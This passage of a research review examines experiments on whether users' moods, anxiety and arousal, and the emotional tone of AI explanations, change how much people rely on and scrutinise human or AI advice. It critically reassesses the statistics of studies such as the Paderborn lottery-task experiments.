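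The results may differ because the earlier effect was exaggerated, as early estimates of mood's effect on life satisfaction were, or because the effect is too small for Shirase to have detected. An experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the average in the large replications on life satisfaction. The emotions that Shirase failed to induce remain untested.

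The difference in results may also have psychological explanations. Merritt tried to induce general good and bad moods, whereas Shirase tried to induce specific emotions, which people can more easily trace to their source and discount. Participants in the later study had probably also used far more automated advice, and affect-as-information theory predicts that feelings matter less to people who know a subject well. But the most likely explanation is that the earlier study exaggerated the effect, because early findings on mood have often shrunk in later research and this explanation requires no special assumptions about either group of participants.

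### Drivers and two-person teams

In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023), Zieger and colleagues asked 48 students to spend 12 minutes writing about something that had made them happy or angry, or about what they had done the day before. The students then sat in a simulator for a car that mostly drove itself. A small humanoid robot beside them described events ahead and sometimes asked them to take over, though they could refuse. Everyone drove once with a robot that was always right and once with a robot that got one detail in three wrong.

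Emotion didn't significantly affect how often people complied with the robots, their general trust in the automation, their overall cognitive trust (confidence in the robot's ability) or their overall affective trust (an emotional bond with it). The result in the paper's title comes from single questions on the affective-trust scale. For example, happy drivers reported more emotional investment in their working relationship with the reliable robot than with the unreliable one. Participants filled in eight questionnaires after each drive, so we'd expect a few such differences by chance.

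The lack of an effect on trust is also weak evidence. The writing task didn't significantly increase happiness, and with 16 people per group, only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more would be significant. Even the robots' reliability had no significant effect on general trust, although every participant experienced both reliability levels, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of mood.

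A result more relevant to scrutiny came from pausing the simulation and asking drivers what they could see, what it meant and what would happen next. Happy drivers scored 52%, compared with 72% for angry drivers and 71% for neutral ones. This fits the idea that happy people pay less attention, but angry drivers scored about the same as neutral ones, so it doesn't support the idea that bad moods make people careful. Happy drivers also complied with the robots about as often as the others, so in this case the difference in attention didn't change reliance.

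The task barely changed reported happiness, so the large gap in attention is odd. Zieger and colleagues suggest that the drivers' mood may have changed without their noticing. A chance difference between small groups is at least as plausible.

Feelings about the machine itself (integral affect) may matter more than feelings from elsewhere (incidental affect). In *Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems*, Montague, Lee and Xu (2015) studied pairs of people who shared a computer while handling several control tasks at once. In one experiment, they manipulated incidental affect and measured integral affect. Positive integral affect was associated with greater trust in the technology, and it helped explain why trust varied with working conditions, including the technology's reliability. Incidental affect also influenced trust, but its influence depended on the level of positive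 integral affect. The link through integral affect could be sensible, since a faulty pump control may annoy people and lead them to trust the system less.

### Anxiety and advice from other people

The most striking results on human advice concern anxiety. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments, which also form a chapter of Brooks's dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013).

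In one experiment, 122 people estimated how much money was in three photographed jars of coins. They then wrote about either a time when they had felt very anxious or how they usually spend their evenings. Finally, they saw another person's estimates and gave new ones, with a bonus for coming within 25 cents of the right answer. The average weight of advice was 0.61 in the anxious group and 0.36 in the neutral group.

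The effect also appeared when the researchers induced anxiety with a film clip about a mountaineering accident or the music from *Psycho*. When people could choose whether to receive advice, 90% of the anxious group asked for it, compared with 72% of the neutral group. Anger, the only other unpleasant emotion in these experiments, made people take less advice than the neutral group did, so the unpleasantness of anxiety can't explain the result.

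Anxious people also seemed worse at telling good advice from bad. The table shows the figures Brooks gives for three of the experiments. The first row shows ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how accurate and reasonable the advice was, and the other two show the weight of advice.

| Better advice or adviser / worse one | Neutral people | Gap | Anxious people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable estimate / far too high | 5.44 / 3.86 | 1.58 | 5.56 / 5.29 | 0.27 |
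| Adviser right 80% of the time / 50% | 0.34 / 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Adviser paid for accuracy / paid when the estimate is too high | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.61 | −0.03 |

This is nearly the opposite of what the mood-as-signal theory predicts. If bad moods make people careful, anxious people should have been especially quick to notice an absurd estimate or an adviser with a reason to mislead them. Under the mood-as-content theory, an unpleasant feeling should have made the advice seem worse, but anxious people rated it more highly on average. Tiedens and Linton's certainty theory correctly predicts that anxiety and anger will have different effects, but it predicts that anxious people will be the careful ones.

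Gino and colleagues argue that anxiety lowers people's confidence in their own judgement, so they give their own estimate less weight and find a wider range of other estimates plausible. Anxious participants reported less confidence, and less confident people took more advice. The researchers also tested whether anxiety makes people take more advice by using up their capacity to think. When participants had to name the colour of a word that spelled a different colour, the mismatch slowed anxious people more than twice as much as those in a neutral mood. But the people it slowed most didn't take significantly more advice.

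Both views could be right about different tasks. People who doubt their own judgement can either check the evidence or defer to someone else, and a photograph of a jar gives them little to check. Another of the experiments used a maths problem that nobody in a pilot study had solved in the three minutes allowed. In that experiment, 68% of anxious people gave the answer their adviser had recommended, compared with 41% of people in a neutral mood. An anxious loan officer with the bakery's accounts in front of her could check them instead of deferring, but we can't tell from these experiments whether she would.

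Anxiety may not have left people worse off. People generally give advice too little weight. In the first experiment, all the advice was within 5% of the truth, so the anxious group's average weight of 0.55 was an improvement on the neutral group's 0.39.

The experiment on advisers' track records is harder to interpret than it looks because even the "less accurate" adviser was well worth listening to. That adviser had supposedly come within 25 cents of the right answer half the time, while the average guess for similar jars in a pilot study was about $2.30 too low. Yet the neutral group gave this adviser a weight of only 0.11. They distinguished between the two advisers but showed serious underreliance, which the anxious group mostly avoided.

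The evidence that anxiety makes people worse at telling good advice from bad is less consistent than the evidence that it makes them rely more on advice. The effect on this ability was clear in ratings of advice quality and significant for advisers' track records. It narrowly missed significance for advisers' conflicts of interest, and again in an experiment where 189 people received estimates that were reasonable, far too high or far too low.

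### Who collected the data, and what other researchers found

In the experiments that used estimation tasks, anxiety's effect on the weight of advice ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. These effects are several times larger than mood effects have tended to be in large replications, so it is very important to find out whether other researchers can reproduce them.

This matters more because Gino's two co-authors on the paper, Brooks and Schweitzer, can't recheck the published analyses. On the website Many Co-Authors, Gino's co-authors record where the data for their joint papers came from. Brooks and Schweitzer both said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, including those on anger and conflicts of interest. They didn't know whether she was involved in the other three, which include the ratings of advice quality and the experiment on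 track records. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results, though Brooks once had the raw data for the track-record experiment. The page contains no finding against this paper.

*Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* (2015), an independent experiment with 127 students, did find the main effect. People who had watched an anxiety-inducing film clip gave more weight to advice on a coin-estimation task than people in a neutral state. The researchers varied how benevolent the adviser was, but not how accurate, so the experiment did not test whether anxiety makes people worse at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice.

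A second experiment in the same paper compared students who scored very high or very low on a questionnaire about lasting anxiety. The two groups took similar amounts of advice. If the results of both experiments hold, anxiety should make one person's reliance vary from day to day more than it makes reliance differ between anxious and calm people. This is a little surprising, since people prone to anxiety should feel anxious more often. The researchers suggest that the high-scoring students' momentary anxiety was weaker than the kind a film clip produces.

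In another independent test, *Social learning under acute stress*, Cingl put 140 people through either a stressful procedure or a control one, expecting stressed people to give more weight to what they saw others decide. Cortisol levels, heart rates and a mood questionnaire confirmed that the procedure was stressful, but it had no effect on participants' decisions. Gino and colleagues count stress as a form of anxiety, so their theory predicts an effect. The results may differ because Cingl's participants were updating probabilities in a simple, well-defined task, which may cause less self-doubt than guessing the value of a jar of coins.

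Even if anxious people rely more on other people, they may not rely more on machines. Gino and colleagues suggest that anxiety also makes people want contact with others, which an X-ray aid can't offer. Shirase's experiment tried to induce five emotions, including fear, which Gino and colleagues treat as a form of anxiety. It found no significant relationship between emotion and reliance on the aid. This is only weak evidence against extending the anxiety result to automated advice, because some of the inductions didn't work.

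### Gratitude, pride, anger and shame

Anxiety and anger are both unpleasant, but they had opposite effects on advice-taking. In *Emotions in advice taking*, de Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti (2014) explain such differences by considering both valence (whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant) and agency (whether it focuses on oneself or someone else). Gratitude and pride are both pleasant, for example, but people feel grateful to others and proud of themselves. In five experiments, the effect of valence on advice-taking depended on agency. How capable people thought the adviser was helped explain this result.

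According to *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation*, a blog post that appears to describe these experiments, pleasant feelings increased advice-taking when they focused on others, and unpleasant feelings did so when they focused on oneself. Grateful or ashamed people should therefore take more advice, and proud or angry people less. Anxiety isn't always about oneself, but if it works by making people doubt their own judgement, its effect should resemble that of shame.

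There is little other evidence on these emotions. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) found in two experiments that gratitude from an unrelated source made people more receptive to advice and anger made them less so. The paper shares two authors with the anxiety experiments, so it isn't an independent check on the anger result.

Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2026), in *Age, anger, and gratitude*, tried to induce anger or gratitude in 132 adults online by having them recall past events. The inductions failed, so they looked instead at how positive people's mood was. People in better moods thought the advice was more accurate, but they didn't take more of it.

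Kalker (2020), in *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, tested whether people who understand their emotions well can keep them from affecting unrelated decisions. The 152 online participants were in a grateful, angry or neutral condition. Emotional intelligence made no detectable difference to how these conditions affected advice-taking.

If de Hooge and colleagues are right, "happiness" may be too broad a category for predicting reliance. When asked to write about a happy event, one driver in a simulator might describe winning a prize, while another might describe a friend's kindness. If pride makes people less receptive to advice and gratitude makes them more receptive, the two effects would partly cancel out, and happiness would seem to have little effect on average. Researchers who have kept their participants' written memories could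 test this by sorting the memories into those of pride and those of gratitude, then comparing how much each group relied on the advice.

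## Experiments on users' emotional state and AI explanations

Very few experiments have looked at people's feelings and AI explanations together. Most of them come from one project run by economists and computer scientists at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany. According to TRR 318's *Project A03*, they aim to build a machine that recognises a user's emotions and takes them into account when explaining something. These experiments come closest to testing whether Ines and Robert would respond differently to the same three reasons.

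### The lottery task

Most of the experiments use a version of the same task:

1. The participant answers about eleven questions on matters such as health, political views and willingness to take risks at work. The system scores each answer as pointing towards more or less risk, and adds up the scores to estimate the person's "risk type".
2. The participant sees ten pairs of lotteries. In each pair, lottery A is safer and lottery B is riskier. The chance of winning the larger prize rises from one pair to the next, so B gradually becomes more attractive. The participant marks the pair at which they would switch from A to B, and a later switch means they are more cautious.
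3. A virtual robot head, called Floka or Flobi, recommends a switching point to match the person's risk type and usually explains why.
4. The participant chooses again, and a random draw decides how much they win.

When the researchers induce an emotion, they do so before the first choice.

In the standard version of this lottery, A pays 2.00 or 1.60 and B pays 3.85 or 0.10, so someone who cared only about average winnings would switch at the fifth pair. Suppose Ines dislikes risk and switches at the eighth. If Floka recommends the sixth and she settles on the seventh, her weight of advice is 0.5. If one of the ten pairs is drawn for payment, switching at the sixth pair instead of the fifth lowers average winnings by less than two cents, so participants have little reason to study the advice closely.

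### Advice without a right answer

Lammert and Richter (2024), in *Humans in XAI*, describe the recommended switching point as the participant's optimal choice, and count an explanation as successful if it moves people towards that point. They argue that people have a fairly stable taste for risk, but that emotions or a confusing task can lead them to make choices that don't suit them. If so, advice based on a questionnaire they answered while calm could bring them back to what they really want.

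But the recommendation can be no better than the questionnaire, which mostly records whether someone's answers are above or below a survey median. Ines's own sense of how much risk she likes may be more accurate than Floka's recommendation. If she rejects the advice, she may be ignoring a useful correction or rightly trusting her own preferences, and we can't tell which from the experiment. We therefore can't classify following the advice as overreliance or good judgement, and we can't calculate discrimination because the researchers have no set of wrong recommendations to compare with right ones.

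Reading the explanation carefully wouldn't help much either. In what Lammert and Richter call a guided explanation, the system selects three reasons to fit its recommendation. The first two both favour risk if it recommends a risky choice, both favour caution if it recommends a cautious one, and are split if the recommendation falls in between. The third depends on how the participant's first choice differs from the advice. A participant could check that the system has reported their answers correctly, but the answers it left out might support a different choice.

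Emotions could also change reliance without affecting how people read the explanation. Lammert and Richter found that people were about 5 percentage points more likely to take the advice for each extra step between their first choice and the recommendation. If anxiety moved people's first choices one step further from the recommendation, it could therefore increase advice-taking by about 5 points, even if anxious people read the explanation as carefully as everyone else.

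### Happy and anxious participants

Schütze, Lammert and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional Debiasing Explanations for Decisions in HCI*, used the lottery in two laboratory studies. Participants spent five minutes recalling an event that had made them happy or anxious. Judging by their own reports, this produced the intended emotion, and in the second study heart rates rose more in the anxious group.

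The researchers expected happy people to take more risks, because happiness tends to come with a feeling of certainty, and anxious people to take fewer. The trend went the other way. This weakens the argument that the advice corrects an emotional bias, because the researchers predicted the wrong direction for that bias.

In the second study, participants also received a recommendation with an explanation meant to counteract the influence of their emotions. The system was a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a person secretly controlled what looked like a machine. *Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), a dissertation that covers most of the project's experiments, reports that only six participants changed their decision. Schütze and colleagues give the share as 26%, which implies about 23 participants. Some of those who changed moved away from the advice. Six changes are far too few to tell whether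 happy or anxious people rely more on an explained recommendation.

The researchers also used a webcam to try to detect emotions from participants' faces. This didn't work well, partly because of how people held their heads and how little emotion they showed. A system that adapts to its user's feelings would first have to detect them, which was difficult even in a laboratory with people who had just recalled emotional events.

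### The effect of explanations without induced emotions

Lammert and Richter next tested different explanations on 742 people online, without inducing any emotion. Everyone received a recommendation, but the message that followed it varied. The table leaves out the 80 people whose first choice matched the advice and who kept it. The last column combines Lammert and Richter's separate figures for people who took the advice and people who didn't.

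| Message after the recommendation | Took the advice | Average distance of final choice from advice |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it matches the person's risk type | 50.7% | 1.8 steps |
| Authoritarian: any other decision would be inappropriate | 57.9% | 1.8 steps |
| Transparent: a table of every answer and its effect | 58.1% | 2.1 steps |
| Emotional: the person's current feelings, and a warning that emotions can bias choices | 60.6% | 1.7 steps |
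| Guided: three selected reasons | 61.5% | 1.5 steps |

The authoritarian message gave no reasons, yet about as many people took the advice after reading it as after seeing the full table. This suggests that most of the extra reliance, if real, doesn't come from people weighing the reasons.

The differences between the explanation groups and the bare recommendation may not be real. The largest, for guided explanations, has a p-value of .073, which Lammert and Richter treat as evidence by using a threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. Even with all four explanation groups combined, the difference of about 9 points narrowly misses the usual threshold.

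"Taking the advice" also included any move towards the recommendation, even one that overshot it. People who are unsure about a lottery may choose differently the second time for no particular reason, and some will happen to move in the recommended direction. No group chose twice without advice, so we don't know how often this happened.

Among people who took the advice, those who saw only the recommendation ended up closest to it and reported more trust than those in every other group except the transparent one. Explanations may make people less trusting, or the recommendation alone may have persuaded only people already inclined to trust Floka, while the explanations also persuaded some sceptics.

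### Calm and aroused users

*Human Emotions in AI Explanations* (Thommes, Lammert and colleagues, 2024) used the same five kinds of message to test whether the best explanation depends on how the user feels. The study split participants at the median twice, once by how aroused they were and once by how pleasant their feelings were, and compared the weight of advice in each half.

According to Lammert's summary, emotionally aroused people relied more on advice with a guided or emotional explanation than on advice with none. Calmer people relied more on advice without an explanation than on advice with a guided one. The pleasantness of people's feelings had no consistent effect.

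If this is right, the usual comparison between happy and sad people misses the part of mood that matters most here. Elation could affect how people use an explanation much as anger does, and differently from contentment. Ines, who is excited about the football, would be more likely than Robert, who is tired, to follow advice given with three short reasons.

Lammert suggests that aroused people have less capacity for complex information, so a short explanation suits them. This would explain why the full table didn't produce the same pattern. But three short reasons might also make the AI look competent, and aroused people might be less inclined to question that impression. Both accounts predict more reliance. Because the experiment included no wrong advice, we can't tell whether aroused people understood the explanation better or were easier to persuade.

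The result for emotional explanations may have a different cause. People who are physiologically aroused have good reason to take a warning about emotional bias seriously, while people who feel calm can reasonably ignore it. In terms of affect-as-information theory, the warning could prompt aroused people to discount their feelings.

These findings may be due to chance. With four kinds of explanation and two dimensions of feeling, an explanation's effect could depend on the user's state in eight ways. If none of these effects were real, we would still expect at least one significant result about a third of the time. Two would be less likely, but the two significant results aren't independent, because both depend on the same group that received no explanation. If the calm people in that group happened to follow the advice unusually often, or the aroused people unusually seldom, every kind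 of explanation would seem to work better for aroused people.

It also isn't clear how participants became aroused. Richter, Schütze and colleagues, in *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding*, say that the experiment induced emotions by having people recall past events, but Lammert describes the setting as emotionally neutral. In either case, a median split groups people by how aroused they were rather than by random assignment. People who report being tense may also be less confident or less used to lotteries, and those differences could explain why they respond more to an explanation.

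Paderborn University's *New paper at the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the finding by saying that highly aroused people react "best" to guided explanations. The word "best" implies that following Floka is good. If the recommendation had been wrong, the same result would show that guided explanations mislead aroused people the most.

*Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* (Lammert, 2025) reports the same pattern in an experiment that also tested a nudge to regulate emotions. Angry participants relied more on advice with a guided or emotional explanation than on advice without one. But the researcher induced anger in every participant, so the experiment can't show whether calm people would have responded differently.

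### Fear, happiness and understanding

Only one of the project's experiments tests how well people in different emotional states take in an explanation. Two papers report it. The preprint *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24 students. The later workshop paper reports on 49 participants, with usable data from 43.

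Participants filled in the questionnaire, then spent five minutes reliving a frightening or happy event. After their first lottery choice, Flobi recommended a risk level and went through their answers one by one. For example, it might tell someone that they were presumably less fond of risk because their political views were rather left-wing. Coloured arrows on the screen showed which way each answer counted. After a second lottery choice, participants named as many of the factors as they could remember, which the researchers call retention. They then sorted the factors by whether each had raised or lowered Flobi's estimate of their appetite for risk, which the researchers call understanding.

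| | Preprint | Workshop version |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 24 (15 fear, 9 happy) | 43 (20 fear, 23 happy) |
| Median pleasantness of feelings, from 1 to 5 | About 3 for fear, 4 for happy | 2 for both |
| Arousal | Tended to be higher in the fear group | Significantly higher in the fear group |
| Effect of induced emotion on recall | p = .69 | p = .75 |
| Effect of induced emotion on understanding | p = .074 | p = .171 |
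| Accepted a wrong explanation | 80% fear, 44% happy | 80% fear, 57% happy |

The induced emotion did not significantly affect recall or understanding overall in either version. The hint of an effect on understanding in the preprint weakened with more participants.

In the workshop version, people in the happy group didn't report more pleasant feelings than people in the fear group. The two groups did differ in arousal, so we can learn little about happiness itself from any difference between them. Both groups had a median pleasantness score of 2, which is fairly unpleasant on the scale described, even though the happy group had just spent five minutes on a happy memory. The researchers may have coded the scale in reverse, but that wouldn't explain why the groups had the same median.

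Looking only at cases where participants thought Flobi had made an error, Richter and colleagues did find that the fear group understood less than the happy group (F(1,158) = 4.30, p = .040). The researchers suggest that fear had already raised people's arousal, and that noticing an error then raised it too far for them to think clearly.

The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The figure of 158 implies that the test treated about 160 answers as if each came from a different person, but there were only 43 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A rough correction, using an estimate of that similarity from another of the researchers' models, raises the p-value to about .07 if the answers were spread evenly over all 43 people, and higher if they came from only some of them. The preprint doesn't report a test with this correction. The comparison also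 covers only errors that people thought they had noticed, so if fear changed which explanations people objected to, the two groups weren't judging comparable material.

The researchers' measurements of facial expressions don't fit their interpretation well either. If noticing an error pushed frightened people into excessive arousal, the AI explanation that really was wrong should have caused strong reactions in the fear group. In the preprint, it produced signs of arousal in about 25% of the fear group and 45% of the happy group. In the workshop version, it was among the explanations that caused the fewest reactions.

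Another analysis in the workshop paper does account for repeated answers from the same person. In that analysis, people understood an explanation less well when their faces showed more bursts of arousal while they were hearing it, with each burst associated with roughly 27% lower odds of a correct answer. But a confusing explanation could make people both frown and answer wrongly, so this doesn't show that arousal impaired their understanding.

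### The accidental wrong explanation

A programming fault caused the wrong explanation. For most participants, Flobi got the effect of their attitude towards the future the wrong way round. They had answered a question about this attitude a few minutes earlier, so they could have noticed the mistake, and some remarked on it aloud. This is the closest the project came to a flawed explanation that a careful user could catch.

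In the larger sample, 80% of the fear group accepted the wrong explanation, compared with 57% of the happy group. This surprised Richter and colleagues, who expected fear to make people suspicious and more careful. The same prediction follows from the theory that a bad mood signals a problem and from Tiedens and Linton's certainty theory. The result looks more like Gino and colleagues' finding that anxious people took more advice and were worse at judging it.

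However, the difference may be due to chance. If the percentages include everyone in both groups, they correspond to 16 of 20 people in the fear group and 13 of 23 in the happy group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. If the larger sample contains the original 24 students, as seems likely, then about 4 of the 5 new people in the fear group and 9 of the 14 in the happy group accepted the explanation, a smaller difference than among the original students.

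It isn't clear what "accepting" the explanation means here either. The researchers asked participants how each answer had affected Flobi's estimate, so someone who realised Flobi was wrong but accurately remembered its explanation could give the same response as someone who had been fooled. The fear group might therefore have only remembered the explanation better. The researchers suggest that people in the happy group may have remembered their own earlier answer better.

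They also propose that participants were guessing from their current feelings. Someone who has just relived a frightening event may feel gloomy about the future and assume that this lowers their appetite for risk. Feelings would then affect judgement directly, without any difference in how carefully participants had listened. This is especially plausible because the fault happened to affect a question about the future, which frightened and happy people would be expected to answer differently. A fault in the explanation about health or political views might have produced no difference.

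Richter and colleagues recorded both lottery choices but report results only on recall and understanding. We therefore don't know whether people who accepted the faulty explanation were also more likely to follow the advice.

Despite these problems, members of the team have begun to build on the results. In *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model*, Schütze, Richter and Wrede (2025) claim that emotions can harm people's understanding of explanations, and they propose a three-stage model of how a system should explain things to emotional users. For emotions induced beforehand, the only evidence for this claim is one test of perceived errors that barely reached significance, and the overall comparisons found no effect.

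### Moderate arousal and advice-taking

Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* describes the most recent experiment, by Maurice Pape, Olesja Lammert and Kirsten Thommes. The 73 participants imagined situations designed to put them in different emotional states, then worked on either a solvable or an unsolvable task while the researchers measured their heart rates. The results make the role of arousal more complicated, because they follow a U-shaped pattern in which people with low or high arousal were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations than people with moderate arousal.

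The 2026 results only partly agree with those from 2024, which suggested that aroused people rely more than calm people on advice that comes with a short explanation. In the 2026 results, reliance also rises from moderate to high arousal, but it falls from low to moderate. An elated user would therefore follow explained advice more than a listless one under the 2024 pattern, while under the 2026 pattern both might follow it more than a user who is moderately alert.

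The two results may be compatible, because a median split can't detect a U-shape. Suppose a study has equal numbers of calm, moderately aroused and highly aroused people, and 60% of the calm group, 40% of the moderate group and 60% of the high group follow the advice. Half of the moderate group would fall on each side of the median, so both sides would average about 53% and arousal would appear to make no difference. The two samples may also have differed in how aroused people were initially, so that "high" arousal in one study was only moderate in the other. One or both patterns may also be due to chance, since 73 people is a very small sample for comparing three levels of arousal.

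Pape interprets the curve as evidence that moderately aroused people "scrutinise recommendations from AI systems more critically". This interpretation fits the old idea that people perform best at a middle level of arousal, but it assumes that people who think carefully will reject the advice. If the advice is good, careful readers should often conclude that it suits them and follow it. An inverted U, with moderately aroused people following the advice most, would have fitted the same theory just as well.

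Differences in confidence could produce the curve without any difference in scrutiny. People who have just failed at an unsolvable task may be agitated and may also doubt their own judgement, which would make them more willing to take advice. People who have just solved a task may be pleasantly alert and confident enough to stick with their first choice. The calmest people may not care much about the task and may accept whatever the system recommends. Heart rate can't separate these possibilities, because it can rise with effort as well as with emotion. Paderborn University reports that the team is now studying whether people with high or low arousal are less interested in the AI's explanations. The results would be more direct evidence about scrutiny.

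The lottery task would provide a better test if half of the participants received a recommendation and explanation based on someone else's questionnaire. Floka might tell a healthy person to avoid risk because their health is poor, and anyone who read the explanation carefully would have a clear reason to reject the advice. If moderate arousal improves scrutiny, moderately aroused people should follow the mismatched advice less often than others, but follow advice based on their own answers at least as often. If moderate arousal only makes people trust themselves more, they should follow both kinds of advice less often.

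This would be a deliberate version of the fault in Richter and colleagues' software. The team also has experience studying error detection, since Thommes, who co-leads the project, co-authored a 2025 study on whether numerical or verbal explanations help people rely on AI appropriately and detect its errors.

### Research by other groups

The project's findings need independent replication, partly because the same few people designed most of the experiments and used the same task. Other groups have studied related questions, but they generally haven't tested how a user's feelings affect reliance on AI advice that comes with an explanation.

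*Does tone matter?* (2026) studied explanations for public transport route recommendations, including in an online experiment with 150 people. In urgent situations, people liked humorous and empathetic explanations less than neutral or authoritative ones. This fits Lammert and Richter's suggestion that an authoritarian tone might work better in an emergency, although they found no advantage for emotional explanations over authoritarian ones even in their calm lottery task. But Lim and colleagues' experiment suggested that people don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. An urgent situation may also change what people need from an explanation, regardless of how aroused they feel.

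In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), about 165 participants in four groups considered moral dilemmas with advice from other people, advice from an AI, advice from an AI that gave its reasoning, or no advice. The researchers measured mood before and after the task because they expected advice to cause inner conflict, especially when it came with reasoning. Positive feelings fell slightly over the session, by about 0.28 standard deviations, and the type of advice made no significant difference to how demanding people found the task. The researchers treated mood as a possible result of the advice, but they could also use the measurements from before the task to test whether people who arrived in a good mood were more likely to adopt the AI's moral judgements, and whether seeing its reasoning changed that.

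## Explanations that themselves change how users feel

An AI's explanation can itself cause feelings in its reader. These feelings could affect oversight differently from the mood the reader was already in.

On any given day, events unrelated to the AI leave some of a bank's officers cheerful and others gloomy, so the effects on their decisions partly cancel out. An explanation's tone can push everyone who reads it in the same direction, which weakens safeguards such as a second reviewer. If two officers each accept half of all wrong recommendations, independently of each other, a quarter get past both. If a soothing explanation raises each officer's acceptance rate to 60%, the share that gets past both rises to 36%. Someone also chooses how the AI words its explanations, whereas outside influences on mood, such as football results, are beyond the bank's control.

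### Emotions and trust in an image classifier

In *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust*, Bernardo and Seva (2023) asked people to identify the species in 25 photos with help from an AI that explained its suggestions. After each photo, participants rated their feelings about the explanation and their trust in the AI. The table shows, in standard deviations, how strongly each group of feelings predicted trust and reliance.

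| Feelings about the explanation | Link to trust | Link to reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, excited, surprised, pleased, amazed | 0.229 | 0.115 |
| Happy, confident, secure, proud, trusting | 0.192 | 0.043 (not significant) |
| Dismayed, afraid, angry, sad | −0.008 (not significant) | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Suspicious, concerned, confused, nervous, anxious | 0.013 (not significant) | −0.012 (not significant) |

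Bernardo and Seva found that people who felt better about the AI's explanations also trusted it more, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that such feelings can calibrate trust. People may have enjoyed the explanations because they already trusted the AI, or an obviously correct identification may have both pleased them and earned their trust. One of the feelings in the second group is "trusting", so a link with trust is almost guaranteed. They also averaged each person's ratings over all 25 photos, so their analysis can't show whether trust rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, as calibration requires.

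The published results in *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust* are based on 143 people, who remained after exclusions from an initial 165. The conference's web page for the paper gives the sample as 123, probably because it describes an earlier stage of the study. Some of the paper's background percentages still fit a sample of 123, so the researchers seem not to have updated all of them.

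A correlation like this is little help in designing explanations. *Affective Design Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a larger study by the same researchers with 202 participants, varied the explanations themselves. People felt more interested and trusting when the AI showed similar examples than when it listed features, and a robotic style made them more dismayed and suspicious than a human-sounding one. Participants also found the robotic explanations less useful, so style may affect trust partly by making an explanation easier to follow. The AI was right 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the version, but the reported results don't separate reliance on right advice from reliance on wrong advice.

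This study also measured the moods people arrived in, which Bernardo and Seva list among the factors that change how people calibrate trust. Among people in bad moods, but not those in good moods, those who had more trusting feelings about an explanation also trusted the AI more. This fits the idea in affect-as-information theory that people give more weight to a feeling when they would expect the opposite one. How useful people found the explanation seemed to matter more to those in good moods, which is hard to reconcile with the view that happy people ignore content. But this difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

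In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 103 people used a similar system for three days. The link between perceived usefulness and trust weakened over that time, while the link between feelings and trust stayed about the same. In interviews, participants said they examined the explanations closely on the first day but mostly treated them as a cue by the third. Bernardo and Seva therefore advise designers to prioritise the emotional side of explanations when people will use a system for longer. This advice is worrying if the goal is oversight, since people who have stopped reading explanations are the most likely to miss an error.

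These papers also show signs of copying mistakes. The first study and the three-day study report identical values, to three decimal places, for five measures of how well their statistical models fit the data, although the models and samples differ. In the 202-person study, the fit measures for people in good and bad moods are identical to those for people with short and long experience of the system. The mood comparison therefore needs checking against the original data.

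### The same reasons in a different tone

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tested tone more directly by having a language model rewrite the same explanation in different tones. Participants rated each item three times, first without an explanation, then with a neutral one, and finally with one in their assigned tone. A control group saw the neutral version again instead.

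In one experiment, 338 people read arguments for one side of controversial questions, such as whether employers should be able to require vaccinations. A humorous tone made them agree less with the argument than a neutral, formal or authoritative tone did. Okoso and colleagues suggest that the humor made the argument seem less credible.

In another experiment, 215 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend, with help from an AI's risk score and explanation. Tone had no overall effect on how much they changed their estimates. It affected their confidence overall, but no two tones differed significantly from each other. Tone also had no overall effect in a third experiment, in which 292 people rated fictional films. Older people responded better to formal advertisements and worse to romantic ones, but the researchers found no significant link between age and the effect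 of tone in the other two experiments.

These results probably understate the effect of tone, because people had already rated every item twice and may have wanted to be consistent. The results also don't show whether tone makes people accept errors. The researchers used only defendants for whom the AI's score matched that of an existing risk tool, so nobody saw deliberately wrong advice. They also didn't measure how the explanations made people feel.

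It is also hard to change tone without changing content. The neutral explanation for one 51-year-old defendant attributes the low risk to age and a minimal criminal history. The humorous version adds that the defendant is "more into knitting than committing crimes", which is a stronger claim.

Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured people's feelings in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. Each of 270 people watched three short simulated clips of a self-driving car. In one clip the car only announced what it was doing, in another it also gave a reason in neutral language, and in the third it gave the same reason in soothing, empathic words. The soothing version improved people's emotional experience by 0.18 points on five-point scales compared with the neutral reason.

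The soothing version also lowered perceived risk by 0.34 points compared with no reason, but the neutral reason lowered it by 0.25, and the difference between the two was not significant. Most of the reassurance therefore seems to have come from being given a reason. The analysis treated each person's three ratings as coming from different people, which usually makes differences between styles harder to detect, so the soothing words may have had a small extra effect. Participants only filled in questionnaires, so we don't know whether people who felt safer would have paid less attention to the road.

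### Warm and flattering chatbots

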